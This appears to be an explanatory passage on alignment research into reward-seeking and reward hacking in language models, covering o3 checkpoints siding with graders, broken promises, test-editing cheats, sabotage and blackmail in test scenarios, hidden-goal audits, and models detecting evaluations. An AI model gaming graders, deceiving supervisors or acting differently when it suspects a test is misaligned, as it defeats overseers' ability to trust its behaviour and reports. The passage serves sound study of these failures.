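They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy read that the grader preferred one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The measure of reward-seeking is

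(rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the preferences are reversed).

The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to help them. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in their early experiments.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, but in three of four groups of tasks its results showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, which had learned its role least well of the three, rather than to the method.

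They then tested checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without any safety training. The first experiments used neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little.

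Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
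| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean the documents made it dishonest. The 9% is more informative, because a tester who saw only that copy might conclude that it valued honesty, although the same model usually broke its promise when it held a different belief about its grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

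This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made these checkpoints more sensitive to what they believed the grader wanted, as the argument about substitute goals predicts. But the evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and released models also receive safety training. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

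The reward-seeking was also partly visible. In separate tests, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts and aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42%. Reading a model's reasoning would therefore catch many of these cases, but not all. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was considering a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

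### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. A model could learn one such trick without becoming a reward-seeker in general. To see whether the two go together, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On one choice of programming style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the cheats, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned something broader than a trick.

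Learning to cheat can also lead to other misconduct. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that were open to reward hacking. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by, for example, ending the program before any test ran. They then tested it in scenarios such as one where it could frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Misalignment rose along with cheating, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

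As with insecure code, the likely explanation is that the model associates cheating with bad character. The effect of inoculation prompting supports this. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, it still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't. Riché and colleagues report that the same technique reduced the spread by 75–90% in MacDiarmid's experiments. However, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

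Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). The model's stated view of reward hacking therefore did not predict how further training would affect it. Højmark and colleagues use the same technique to change beliefs, so their results may have a similar weakness, although their documents clearly did change behaviour.

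The 75–90% reduction may also overstate how much of the misalignment is gone. *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common remedies can leave it in place but confine it to prompts with certain triggers. Riché and colleagues confirmed this for inoculation prompting, where prompts that contradicted the original instruction, copied its structure or merely shared its keywords could bring the unwanted trait back. The plain version of their inoculation adapters left fewer and much weaker triggers.

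### Looking for a goal that someone planted

Researchers can practise finding hidden goals by planting one in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about the quirks of the programs that score chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model went on to exploit others described only in the documents. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. Three found the objective with the help of the model's parameters and training data, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

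The result is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models. But the training data contained documents that described the quirks, so searching the data could reveal them. The data might contain no such description of an unplanned goal.

Developers increasingly use language models as auditors, because people can't examine every model by hand. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that current auditing systems largely fail against models hardened to resist them. They trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to do better. With their first two rewards, the auditor learned to hack the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established.

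They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models with no hidden behaviour so that the auditor would not learn to raise false alarms. The auditor eventually scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models it trained on had their hidden behaviour written into their instructions, which is an easier case than a goal learned in training. However, the auditor also did well on some models that had acquired their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning.

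### What a clean test record can show

Suppose that developers have tried to remove a bad habit or goal and want to confirm that it is gone. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent tests, the probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce 1,000 failures.

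Tests are often less independent than this calculation assumes. Riché and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with ten answers to each of 48 questions, and they note that their confidence intervals treat all 480 answers as independent. If there were no failures in 480 independent answers, the limit would be about 0.6%. If the ten answers to each question always agreed, 480 answers without a failure would count as only 48 tests, and the limit would be about 6%.

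More seriously, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A model that misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears can pass a million tests that don't contain the phrase. Dubiński and colleagues' triggers pose the same problem, as did CoinRun, where the agent could have passed any number of tests with the coin at the end of the level.

The difference between testing and use can itself be a trigger. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but classifies 90% of them as likely tests. Only the other 300 would show how it behaves when it doesn't, so the limit for such conditions would be 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.1%.

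Højmark and colleagues found cases where a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its choice, though such suspicion doesn't necessarily change behavior. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a test, and wrote its program in the user's style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can therefore look well aligned in a test meant to expose it. For this reason, the researchers implant beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They are unsure whether this method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone had changed its beliefs.

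Tests that look inside the model don't rely on its behaviour, but a goal can remain after a probe stops detecting it, for the same reasons that a concept can.

### Where removing a correlation would help

Removal is most promising when developers can detect the substitute for the intended goal. The obvious approach to reward hacking is to have a monitor detect it and to penalise the model, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tried another method:

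1. During training, use a monitor to flag answers that cheat.
2. Let the flagged answers change only a designated set of parameters.
3. Delete those parameters after training.

The method prevented reward hacks, including some that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. Presumably the detected and undetected hacks had enough in common for the same parameters to learn both. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model that can cheat in many different ways.

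The method depends on some answers being recognisably bad. A model that seeks reward on a task with an accurate grader gives the same answer as a model with the intended goal, so there is nothing to flag. Developers could instead try to erase the model's concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Some of the lost reward may have come from cheating, which developers would want to remove. But a model, like a programmer, needs to think about what a test checks, so erasing the concept could also damage useful abilities, much as erasing word overlap did.

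Better graders would help only partly. If the developers in the earlier example corrected the 20 faulty tests, a model that aimed to pass the grader's tests would lose its advantage. But both goals would then earn the reward in all 1,000 tasks, so the reward would still not favour the intended one.
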